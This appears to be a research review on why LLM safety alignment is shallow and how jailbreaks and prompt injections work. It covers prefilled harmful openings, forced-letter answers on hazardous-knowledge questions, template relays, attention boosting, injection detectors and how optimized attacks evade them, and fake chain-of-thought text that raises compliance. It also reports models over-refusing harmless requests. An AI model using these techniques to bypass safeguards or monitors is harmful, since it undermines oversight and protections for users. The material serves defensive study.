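Base models learn from ordinary text that someone who opens with a refusal seldom goes on to help. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by raising the probability of a refusal's first words and relying on what the model learned in pretraining for the rest.

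To see whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

D = sum over all possible next tokens w of p_chat(w) × log(p_chat(w) / p_base(w))

D is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. If the base model gives the refusing token a probability of 10% and the chat model gives it 99%, D is about 2.2. If the probabilities are 50% and 55%, D is 0.005. In both the Llama and Gemma models, D was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

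The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability of its first words. If someone else supplies those words, the outcome depends on how likely the model is to continue the answer. When Qi and colleagues started the reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40 tokens.

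The words have this effect because of their position. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, placed the same agreeable opening either inside the user's message or at the start of the assistant's turn. Llama-2-7B-Chat never complied when the opening was in the user's message, but it complied 16%, 26% and 58% of the time on three benchmarks when the opening began the assistant's turn. An adversary therefore needs some control over the assistant's turn, which someone typing into an ordinary chat window doesn't normally have.

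### Why training leaves later words alone

Qi and colleagues suggest that training does little to teach models to refuse later in a reply. People who write example refusals don't naturally begin with harmful advice and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for them to penalize.

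*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) adds an explanation based on the size of the training updates. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the score of the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal starts with a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95, but if a later word already has a probability of 0.98 because it follows naturally from the words before it, the push is only 0.02. The model therefore learns mainly from how refusals begin, even when the training examples contain complete refusals.

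Lyu and colleagues call the underlying tendency autoregressive consistency. They define it as the model assigning a probability above 1 − ε to every next token after some point in the reply, where ε is small. They prove that under this condition the updates from later tokens are on the order of √ε. If the training steps are small enough, the model's later predictions stay close to the base model's. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and a common form of preference training.

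Real models only roughly meet this condition. Lyu and colleagues measured the next-token probabilities that two Llama base models gave to 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average rose sharply after the first few tokens but leveled off at around 0.5, far from 1. A token with a probability of 0.5 still gets half the maximum push.

They reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, because many wordings would do equally well. This defense is reasonable, since much of the remaining push may teach the model to prefer one polite wording over another, which wouldn't make it better at stopping a harmful answer. But the theorem doesn't establish this, so it is better evidence that shallow alignment could arise this way than of how much of it does. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also look for the cause in how the model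 changes during training.

The theory also predicts that the start of the reply isn't special. If models continue the pattern of their recent text, a harmful passage should redirect them even after they have begun a proper refusal. Lyu and colleagues put short harmful passages at random points in refusals, and Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continued with harmful content more than 75% of the time. A ten-token passage could be enough. Further training to recover from harmful openings protected Llama-2 less well against later passages, which succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for passages at the start.

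### Blocking the influence of an answer already begun

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested how an agreeable opening continues to influence the reply. It used attention knockout to stop roughly the first nine generated tokens from attending to the opening. As a control, it removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

| Model and measure | Nothing blocked | Attention to the opening blocked | Control |
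|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat model, refusals | 3% | 24% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat model, harmful content | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, harmful content | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model, harmful content | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The automatic score for harmful content misses some harmful prose, so the size of each drop is more informative than the score itself. Blocking the same attention later in the reply had almost no effect. When the early attention was blocked, still only 4% of harmless requests were refused. Refusals by Phi-3-mini, a model from another developer, rose to 25%, compared with 1% for the control.

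The base models depend on the opening in much the same way as the chat models do, even though they have no safety training for it to suppress. The opening therefore seems to work mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, rather than by suppressing a safety mechanism. Safety training does affect where probability goes once the opening's influence weakens. When the block took probability away from compliant words, the 1.5B chat model moved about eight times as much of it to refusal words as the base model did.

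Blocking attention to the opening restored only a minority of refusals. One reason is that the block can't affect the first generated token, which the model computes at the last token of the opening. Later tokens can then continue from that first one. The opening may also act through routes other than direct attention. In the 7B chat model, where the opening was less effective even without the block, blocking attention to it didn't clearly restore refusals.

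Deng and colleagues describe a similar competition between attention heads, most of them in the middle and late layers. They call a head a "safety head" if switching it off made the agreeable opening more effective, and a "continuation head" if switching it off made the opening less effective. Because the names are based on these effects on attack success, they aren't independent evidence of what the heads compute.

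With this cue, the model fairly clearly still judges the content. The opening comes after the request, so it doesn't change how the model reads the request. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a harmfulness probe gave average scores of 0.91 to 0.98 out of 1 to the requests that four models went on to answer. Alarming words alone don't explain these scores. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful requests scored 0.98 with or without such words, while harmless requests that contained them scored only 0.23.

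The harm signal still had some influence on the reply. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one 63 to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. So the model represents the harm internally, but a strong enough opening overrides that signal.

The model can also still refuse if its activations are pushed toward refusal. The researcher computed the average difference between the model's activations when it was refusing and when it was complying, then added that difference during the first half of the reply. This raised refusals from about 0% to 74% on requests not used to compute the difference, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

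### The template as a relay

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models' safety decisions rely too heavily on the template tokens between the request and the reply. They tested six Llama, Gemma and Mistral chat models with up to 9 billion parameters on pairs of harmful and harmless requests of equal length.

At the last template token, some attention heads shifted attention away from the request and toward the other template tokens when the request was harmful. For example, one head in Llama-3-8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request but to the template word "assistant" in a harmful one.

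Leong and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information it attends to. They ran the model on a harmful request and replaced the vectors that attention heads copy from earlier tokens with vectors from a harmless request. They did this either at the request's own tokens or at the template tokens before the last one, then measured how far the last token's activation moved toward the pattern typical of harmless requests.

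Replacing the template vectors in a few important heads had a large effect, while replacing the request's vectors had much less effect in most models, even across many heads. When the model processes the last token, it seems to get most of its information about harm from the template tokens rather than from the request.

The template tokens carry information about harm only because earlier layers have copied it from the request, so the model still depends on the request's content, by way of the template. The experiment replaced the information that the last token received directly from the request, but not the information that the other template tokens had already received from it.

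Models also differ in how much they depend on the relay. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found heads at the last token that attended directly to the harmful request.

A relay can still be a weak point. Leong and colleagues tested this by replacing vectors at the template positions while the model wrote its reply, leaving the request unchanged. The models then complied about as often as they did under three known jailbreaks, or more often. The difference was especially large for the two Llama-3 models, which had resisted some of those jailbreaks. These models may seem safer in ordinary tests while still depending heavily on the few template positions. But replacing the vectors requires access to the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that text alone could have the same effect.

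Leong and colleagues trained probes at each layer and template position of Llama-3-8B to connect the relay to text-only attacks. When an attack failed, the harm signal at the last few template tokens started low but rose sharply in the middle layers to about the level of an ordinary harmful request. The signal rose only a little in successful attacks.

The probes can't establish that the model failed to judge the content, although it looks that way. Leong and colleagues trained them at template positions, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations can follow the model's response more than the harm in the request. A low score in the template could therefore mean that the model never detected the harm, or that it did but the information didn't reach the template.

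The replacement experiment is easier to interpret because the model processed the harmful request normally before the researchers overwrote part of the result. At least in that case, the model complied despite whatever it had already computed about the request.

The same signal can be useful outside the template. Leong and colleagues used a template probe to monitor the reply and added the harm direction whenever the probe detected harmful content. In Gemma-2-9B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 94.3% of the time without this defense and 11.9% with it. In Llama-3-8B, the success rate fell from 56.6% to 16.2%. The models' dependence on the template therefore seems to result from training, not from a limit on where the signal can work. *Any-Depth Alignment* also reports that safety behavior is concentrated in the tokens that open the assistant's turn.

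### When the answer has to be a letter

Changing the opening or the template requires some control over the assistant's turn, but anyone who can send text can ask for an answer in a particular format. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested this with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also made an open-ended version by removing the four options and rewording questions that referred to them.

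Llama-3.1-8B, sampled ten times on each open question, refused about 10% of the time. Qwen3-8B, sampled eight times, refused about 1% of the time. The refusals were concentrated on certain questions. In multiple-choice form, both models almost always chose a letter, even for questions they usually refused in open form, and they were about as likely to choose the right letter for those questions as for questions they never refused.

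Epifantsev and colleagues followed the decision through the layers with a tuned lens, a small trained function that estimates from a middle layer's activations which token the model will produce. For refusals, they tracked the probability of "I", which began 99.5% of Llama's refusals of open questions and 1.7% of its other answers.

| Measurement in Llama-3.1-8B | Open question | Multiple choice |
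|---|---|---|
| First token forms | "I" rises gradually from about layer 11 | Correct letter rises steeply at layers 15–18 |
| Probability of "I" in the middle layers | Higher for questions that the model usually refuses | Near zero for all questions |
| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction at layer 11, for usually refused questions | 0.11–0.12 | 0.035–0.038 |

The similarity falls about threefold, to nearly the level of harmless prompts (0.03). Clearly harmful prompts score about 0.34, so even the open questions produce a fairly weak refusal signal. In Qwen, the letter forms at layers 22 to 25, but the Qwen result adds little support because the similarities in both formats are close to zero and the comparison includes only 67 refused questions.

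The near-zero probability of "I" is partly a result of the method. Epifantsev and colleagues trained a separate lens for each format, and the one for multiple-choice prompts learned from final outputs that are almost always letters. The lower similarity with the refusal direction is better evidence that something changes inside the model, because it doesn't depend on the lens.

### Whether the letter suppresses the refusal

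Epifantsev and colleagues propose that a fast process for choosing an answer letter suppresses the slower build-up of refusal. To test this, they switched off the ten attention heads in Llama that contribute most to the answer letters. On questions that the model usually refuses in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64 or 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little.

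The two outputs seem to compete, but the effect is small. When the correct letter lost probability, about a third of the loss went to "I", and the letter remained roughly 13 times as likely as "I". In Qwen, the letter was harder to displace and refusal didn't return. Epifantsev and colleagues note that the same was true under the system prompt that forces a letter.

The order of the layers also makes it unlikely that these heads cause most of the suppression. The similarity with the refusal direction is already low at layer 11, before the model forms its answer letter at layers 15 to 18. The removed heads are in layers 24 to 31, so something earlier must have kept the refusal signal low. These heads may mostly write out a choice the model has already made.

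A simpler experiment by Epifantsev and colleagues gives a better indication of the cause. They kept the question and its four options but varied the instructions. Without any instructions, Llama's probability of "I" was about 0.5 on 154 questions that it usually refused in open form. Saying that this was a multiple-choice question left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52, but telling the model to reply with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05. Three wordings gave similar results, and it made no difference whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.

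So the options alone don't stop most refusals. Refusals drop mainly because the model has to answer with a letter, which leaves no room for the usual opening of a refusal. An agreeable opening has a similar effect, but here the model produces the first word itself, in a format that doesn't offer refusal as a choice.

Some of the drop in refusals could still be sensible, because a single letter contains less information than a written explanation, and the person asking must already have a short list that includes the right answer. But the letter does identify that answer, and a model that judged the consequences wouldn't necessarily treat that as harmless. Epifantsev and colleagues measured refusal but not whether the model recognized harm, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the drop reflects a judgment about consequences.

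It is therefore unclear whether the model fails to judge these questions or judges them but the letter instruction overrides that judgment. Without the letter instruction, the model has a high probability of refusing the same questions and options, so it can treat the content as something to refuse. But in these tests the instruction always came before the question, so it could have changed how the model read the question from the start. Putting the instruction after the question would rule out that explanation.

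### What a multiple-choice safety score measures

Developers often use multiple-choice benchmarks because they are easy to grade, and their safety frameworks draw partly on such tests. A high WMDP score is good evidence that a model knows hazardous facts and can select them, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model would explain them when asked. In tests by Epifantsev and colleagues, the number of times a model refused an open question had no statistically significant correlation with whether it chose the correct multiple-choice answer.

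This can make a model look less safe or safer than it is. A model that answers every hazardous question might seem to have failed safety training, although it may refuse many of them as open-ended questions. A low score might suggest that a model is well defended, when it may not know the answers and might still try to give them.

Testing only with open questions doesn't solve the problem, since a user can also ask the model to answer with a letter. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting results for both formats so that any gap is visible. Reporting the exact answer instruction would also help, because two tests with the same questions and options could give very different refusal rates if their instructions differ.

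The size of the gap in other models is uncertain, because the internal measurements come from two 8-billion-parameter models that both answered without writing out their reasoning first. The behavioral evidence is somewhat broader. Epifantsev and colleagues cite a study of 14 models in which forced-choice questions increased policy violations, and another study in which switching between open and multiple-choice questions changed safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points.

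## Instruction following as competition for attention

Adversarial suffixes weaken refusals partly by drawing attention away from the harmful request. Conflicts between instructions may work similarly, with the model following whichever instruction receives the most attention, no matter who wrote it. An instruction hidden in an email could then override the user's even if the model doesn't treat the email's author as having authority.

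In a prompt injection, a model obeys text from an untrusted source as if it came from a trusted one. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured attention from the last token of the prompt in Llama-3-8B. With ordinary data, certain heads attended strongly to the original instruction. When the data contained an injected instruction, those heads shifted their attention toward it, and more successful types of attack left less attention on the original. This fits the competition view, but it is only a correlation. A model might attend to an instruction because it is already set to follow it.

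### Instructions as rules

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare et al., 2025) models this competition mathematically. It builds on Logicbreaks, a framework that treats a transformer layer as applying if-then rules to a list of facts. A rule such as "If the question is about investments, decline" applies when its condition matches the current facts, and attention combines the conclusions of all the applicable rules to update the list. Some rules come from the instructions and competing ones come from the rest of the prompt and the reply so far, but the calculation takes no account of who wrote each rule.

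Suppose that m instruction rules and k rival rules apply. The idealized model gives them all equal attention scores and almost no attention to anything else. Adding a constant B to the scores of the instruction rules multiplies their weights by e^B before the softmax rescales the total to 1:

instruction share = m·e^B / (m·e^B + k)

With two instruction rules (m = 2) and eight rivals (k = 8), the instructions start with 20% of the attention. Setting B to 1.39 makes e^B about 4 and raises their share to 8/16, or 50%. With 98 rivals, the same boost raises their share from 2% to only 7.5%. Rivals therefore take most of the attention when they greatly outnumber the instruction rules, and each step of the reply adds another rival.

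A single rival can also win by being strong. In this model, a fact counts as true if its value is at least 2/3 and false if it is at most 1/3. To push a true fact from 1 down to 1/3, a hostile rule needs a strength κ of at least

κ = (2/3) × (m·e^B + k) / μ

where μ is a fixed scale, and a small error term is left out. If μ is 10, the boost in the example raises the required strength from 0.67 to 1.07. But it also weakens helpful rules in the user's text. One such rule used to add 10/10 = 1 to a new fact's value and now adds 10/16 = 0.63, which is too little to make the fact true. The model would obey the instruction but miss a detail that it needs to answer the question.

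Guardieiro and colleagues tested these predictions on a small model trained to solve logic problems. With a larger B, hostile text had to be repeated more times to cause errors, while accuracy without it fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. But real instructions can seldom be written as such simple rules. Assuming equal scores also excludes the possibility that an attacker's wording attracts extra attention, which is central to the explanation of prompt injection.

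### Boosting attention in language models

To apply the idea to language models, Guardieiro and colleagues add B to the score of every instruction token in every head and layer, a method they call InstABoost. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, set a target share instead. Their method, SpotLight, intervenes only where the instruction receives less than the target, using

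B = log(target share / current share)

If an instruction gets 2% of the attention and the target is 10%, SpotLight multiplies the instruction's weight by 5. After rescaling, the instruction's share is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.98), or 9.3%. PASTA, an older method, reduces the attention that selected heads give to everything except the instruction.

The table shows how often Llama-3-8B did what the instruction asked in the tests by Guardieiro and colleagues.

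| What the instruction asked for | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express a given emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Answer as if seeking power or wealth | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Avoid toxic text | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Answer factual questions correctly | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Comply with harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |

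The emotion results are good evidence that attention to an instruction helps cause a model to follow it. Changing only the attention, with the same prompt and weights, made the model follow the instruction more often. Adding a random vector to the activations produced the requested emotion only 3.3% of the time, so disturbing the model isn't enough to produce this effect.

The last row shows that boosting attention to an instruction can also work against safety training. Llama-3-8B never gave a harmful answer when the prompt alone told it to comply, but it often did when InstABoost increased attention to that instruction. This result is harder to interpret than the emotion results because a random vector produced harmful answers 82.5% of the time. Some of InstABoost's effect may therefore come from disrupting refusal in general. Boosting attention to unrelated tokens by the same amount would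 help separate this disruption from the effect of the instruction itself.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On prompts with one to three easily checked instructions, such as a minimum length, SpotLight raised the average share of replies that followed all of them from 43% to 51%. On a harder benchmark with ten instructions per prompt, they report that it improved scores by over 30%. Over five turns of conversation, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without SpotLight and 9.3% with it, which fits the prediction that accumulating text dilutes an instruction's influence.

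Too much attention to an instruction can make a model's responses worse. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave models a system prompt telling them to refuse requests about listed harmful topics. At the usual target of 10%, SpotLight increased refusals of harmful requests by an average of 6.2% and slightly improved the average response to harmless ones. At higher targets, the models refused more harmful requests but also many more harmless ones that sounded similar. The extra attention made the rule more influential without making the models better at judging when it applied. In tests by Guardieiro and colleagues, a model told to define art in a sad tone described its sadness and ignored the question when SpotLight was set too strong. InstABoost kept replies more relevant than SpotLight did as its strength increased.

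Whoever runs the model can boost attention to any part of the prompt, including an attacker's text if the software marks the wrong passage. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of emphasizing adversarial text to future work. Someone who can only send text can't set B, so they have to find wording that attracts attention on its own.

### Training a model to select one instruction

Training can also change which instruction receives attention. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind et al., 2026) trains two Granite 4.1 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on prompts in which special markers label each instruction and each piece of data. A separate block names the instruction to carry out, and an instruction's authority comes from that block rather than from its wording or position. Ordinary text can't imitate the markers because they are reserved tokens.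 Some training prompts also contain distractor instructions that the model should ignore.

One test prompt contained instructions to summarize, count words and translate, with the word count selected as the one to follow. At layer 31 of the 3B LLMON model, the selected instruction received 23.4% of the attention that went to labeled parts of the prompt, compared with 14.5% in an ordinary chat version of the model. The ordinary model's largest share, 47.5%, went to a distractor. In the LLMON model, no distractor instruction received more than 5.6%.

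Averaged over many prompts with distractors, the selected instruction received 63.8% of the attention that went to instructions at layer 31 in the LLMON model, compared with 15.3% in the ordinary one. In the word-count example, the two models looked alike through the first 20 layers, so the selection seems to happen in later layers.

The comparison exaggerates how distractible the ordinary model is. Both models received the same tokens, but only the LLMON model had learned what the markers meant, so the ordinary model had little basis for choosing the word count over the translation.

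For the attack tests, Shbita and colleagues prompted the ordinary models in their usual chat format. Injections into the data for simple language tasks succeeded 100% of the time against the ordinary 3B model and 0.1% of the time against the LLMON version. For injections into the output of an agent's tools, the success rate fell from 99.2% to 5.6%. LLMON training included 130,000 examples of planted instructions and changed all the model's weights, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the shift in attention.

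The protection is much weaker when the attack is in the user's own message. Those attacks still succeeded about 63% of the time against the LLMON 3B model, down from 82%. The researchers point out that in this case there is no boundary between instructions and data to enforce.

### Detecting injections from attention

If injections draw attention away from the original instruction, a developer could detect them by monitoring that shift. Hung and colleagues selected the attention heads where the shift was clearest, averaged their attention to the instruction, and flagged prompts with a low average. Their detector achieved an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 on two sets of short prompts. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so guessing would score 0.5.

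The method did much worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter injections in the output of their tools. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reports an average score of 0.57 across five models. Tool outputs are much longer than the earlier test prompts, and attention doesn't always shift as expected. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads gave the user's task a larger share of attention when an attack was present, and the original detector ignores such heads.

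Kawasaki and Lee built a classifier that uses all the attention heads. It scored 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on other examples from the same benchmark, but no more than 0.65 after training on different datasets. These scores are rough because they had only 51 AgentDojo samples. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a single attention pattern identifies injections across datasets.

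A detector of injections also doesn't show whether the model will obey them. In one test by Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 injections even with the most basic instruction template. To predict obedience, they computed for each head

ratio = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

They trained one probe on these ratios to detect injections and another to predict whether the model would follow them. The second probe had an average AUROC of 0.953 across six models and four tasks. Using the detection probe for the same prediction gave only 0.707.

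The two probes relied on largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, detection needed about 10 heads per task, while predicting obedience typically used 100 to 300. Some of the heads in the obedience probe attended relatively more to the original instruction when the attack succeeded. Which instruction the model follows therefore depends on a broader pattern, not simply on which one gets the most attention. Some heads shift attention toward an injected instruction even when the model ignores it.

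### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can search for text that evades it. Qin and colleagues gave simulated attackers access to their probes' scores and had them optimize injections against Qwen3-8B. Before optimization, 0.6% of attacks both controlled the model and got past the defense. The strongest optimized attack raised that figure to 24%, or 12 of 50 attempts. Part of the increase came from injections that were better at controlling the model, but evasion also improved, with the defense catching 73% of successful injections, down from 94%. The defense stopped every attempt in the other three optimized conditions.

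*PISanitizer* (2025) makes evasion harder by examining the text under a separate cleaning instruction and removing tokens that attract too much attention. To evade it, an attacker needs text that draws little attention during cleaning but that the model still follows afterward. The paper reports that the defense remained effective against both handwritten and optimized attempts to create such text.

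Monitoring attention can also require a lot of memory and compute. Kawasaki and Lee found that storing the attention weights for a prompt of 2,048 tokens raised peak memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, although they suggest a way to reduce this. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) evaluated an attention tracker mainly on the much smaller Gemma-2-9B because of the compute needed to test it on Gemini models.

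### Whether attention shows what a model uses

Attention weights show how strongly a head attends to each token, but not necessarily how much that token affects the output, because its influence also depends on the vector that the head copies from it. Shbita and colleagues acknowledge that attention is an imperfect proxy for the flow of information and that their measurements don't establish causation.

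This objection is much stronger against the detectors than against the boosting experiments, in which changing attention changed behavior. Qin and colleagues measured attention before the model began its reply, so the reply can't have caused the pattern. But earlier layers may already have selected the injected instruction, causing later heads to attend to it. In the model whose probes they mapped in most detail, the obedience probe relied mainly on middle and late layers, which is consistent with this.

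A more direct test would boost the user's instruction in prompts where an injection normally succeeds and check whether the model returns to the user's task. The closest experiment so far used the small logic model, where boosted rules competed with hostile text. The tests of InstABoost and SpotLight on language models didn't include instructions planted in data.

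## Position, task type and style as cues to who is speaking

Boosting attention to an instruction makes a model more likely to follow it, whoever wrote it. To obey the right person, a model also has to work out where each instruction came from. Developers want models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources by authority. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, use this order:

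system prompt > user > conversation history > tool output

An instruction applies unless it conflicts with one from a higher-ranked source. Suppose the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user asks for a summary of new emails, the question is only information to report. If the user tells the model to answer the emails, the question becomes a request, and the system prompt overrides it.

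The ranking is content-agnostic by design, since authority depends on the source and not the topic. The ranking becomes exploitable when a model infers the source from a cue that an outsider can imitate.

### Perceiving the source or recognizing the attack

A model might ignore a command hidden in a web page because of where the text came from, and this defense would work however the attacker phrased the command. Or it might ignore the command because it resembles attacks from the model's training, and then an unfamiliar phrasing could succeed. Ordinary injection tests don't show which explanation is correct, because they always put the malicious text in the low-ranked role.

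In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the position of the malicious text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on the instruction hierarchy, then gave it system prompts that set a rule, such as declining to give specific investment advice, and user requests that went against the rule. They put an instruction to ignore the rule either in the user's message or at the end of the system prompt.

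| Model | Refusals with the override in the user's message | Refusals with the override in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before this fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after it | 99.8% | 99.2% |

A developer may lift their own rule, so a model that followed the hierarchy should refuse less often when the override is in the system prompt. Fine-tuning almost erased that difference. The model seems to have learned to refuse whenever an override appeared, regardless of its source.

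The test has only 50 prompts. Also, a system prompt that sets a rule and then cancels it contradicts itself, so the model may refuse out of caution. But caution alone doesn't explain why training on the hierarchy made the model less sensitive to role.

### Task type as a cue

To study how models learn roles, Wang and colleagues next trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples, none of them attacks, in which the user's text could be read either as material to process or as an instruction. In one, the system prompt tells the model to classify a question as calling for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The model should reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question.

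The test attacks targeted a model acting as a password checker. Three sets tried to extract its system prompt, and the hijacking set tried to make it grant access. The table shows the share of attacks the model resisted.

| Stage | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust Extraction | TensorTrust Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| After training | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
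| After training with swapped examples added | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

The initial training looks fairly successful, but the failures showed that the model had learned a shortcut. In one failure, the model obeyed a user message that asked it to check the grammar of the phrase that grants access and to output the phrase if it was correct. In its training data, similar tasks had always appeared in the system prompt.

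The researchers therefore swapped the contents of the two roles in their validation examples. A model that tracked roles should have obeyed the text that had been in the user role. The tested model's outputs stayed largely the same, so it had learned which types of task to obey instead of which role. Adding swapped examples to the training data made task type useless as a cue, and resistance improved on all four sets.

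### Distance from the start of the prompt

The swapped examples left another shortcut, because the main instruction still came at the start of the prompt. Real system prompts often open with general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant". Wang and colleagues added remarks like this before the main instruction and tested an attack meant to make the model output a particular word. Accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. The same remarks lowered accuracy much less when they came after the main instruction.

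The added remarks were also instructions, so they might simply have distracted the model. To rule this out, the researchers inserted meaningless tokens in one test. In another, they left the text unchanged and shifted only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. In both tests, the farther the system prompt was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction.

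Wang and colleagues infer that the model gave special authority to the first few tokens and treated everything after them alike, so the main instruction and the attack had equal weight. They suspect that models learn this easily because pretraining already makes the first tokens stand out, as attention sinks show, while pretraining data contains few markers that separate roles.

### A gap between the roles

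The repair that Wang and colleagues propose also uses position IDs. If the last token of the system prompt has position k, the first token of the user's message normally has position k + 1. They give it

position = k + 1 + d

where d is a fixed gap. With k = 8 and d = 512, the user's message starts at position 521 instead of 9. The order of tokens within each role stays the same, and the model learns to use the gap during fine-tuning.

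With the initial training data, the gap raised resistance to the TensorTrust extraction attacks from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma-2-9B. Resistance to hijacking rose less, from 33% to 37% in Llama and from 37% to 50% in Gemma. On the Gandalf Summarization attacks, Llama did slightly worse with the gap (85%, down from 90%). Training the model to represent the role markers more distinctly, without a gap, made little difference.

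The gap also helped against the position shortcut. On prompts with remarks inserted before the main instruction, models trained with a gap did better than models trained on such prompts.

The measured side effects were small. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks fell from 98% to 96 or 97%, depending on the size of the gap, and Gemma's stayed at 100%. General replies changed about as much as they did under ordinary fine-tuning.

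Extra training examples reduced both shortcuts, but only after the researchers had found them. Wang and colleagues expect new shortcuts to keep appearing after each repair. They prefer the gap because it marks every token with its role, whatever the prompt's length or layout. The model still relies on position, but the software now sets position by role, so an attacker can't change it by writing text. The hijacking results show that a model may not use even a reliable cue.

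### Probes for roles

A model that obeys the wrong instruction may have misidentified where the instruction came from, or it may have identified the source correctly and ignored how much authority that source has. Behavior alone can't distinguish these failures, so Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to identify roles from the model's activations. They wrapped each of 250 passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

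For each token, the probe gives the probability of each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought, and the probability of the user role "Userness". They first measured CoTness in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b during a conversation about gardening.

| Tags around the model's reasoning | Average CoTness of the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
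| No tags | 83% |
| Whole conversation tagged as the user's | 85% |

Even when the tags assigned the reasoning to another role, its Userness was only 2%. Its style was enough to produce the signal that the probe had learned from tags.

The pattern held in 200 conversations and four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Users' messages averaged 84 to 99.7% Userness with correct tags, and still 76 to 88% when the researchers tagged them as tool output. The tags therefore affected Userness, but much less than style did.

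The probes don't quite establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that a model can't distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that actually comes from that role. A linear probe reads only a small part of the activations, and the model could store information about the tags elsewhere. The measured confusion matters to the extent that it predicts what the model does.

### Text that imitates the model's reasoning

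A reasoning model normally acts on the conclusions in its own chain of thought. Ye and colleagues tested whether it would also act on text that only imitated its reasoning. Adding such text to harmful requests raised compliance among six OpenAI models from 2025 from at most 4% on any model to about 60% on average. Compliance was 17 to 52% for the three GPT-5 models and above 80% for the other three.

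The researchers then rewrote the imitation to keep its argument but remove the style of the model's reasoning, which cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. In a separate test, they replaced sensible justifications with absurd ones, such as the color of the user's shirt. These worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the sensible ones.

Rewriting a text could also make its argument less persuasive, but the absurd justifications suggest that persuasiveness hardly mattered. The models seem to have accepted the text as a conclusion they had already reached. Style was thus a content-agnostic cue that led them to accept the text without evaluating the reasons given.

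The probe results fit this explanation. In gpt-oss-20b, the imitation had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten imitation. Across 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. Half of these attempts used the rewritten version, so the trend partly reflects the difference between the two versions.

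### Commands that seem to come from the user

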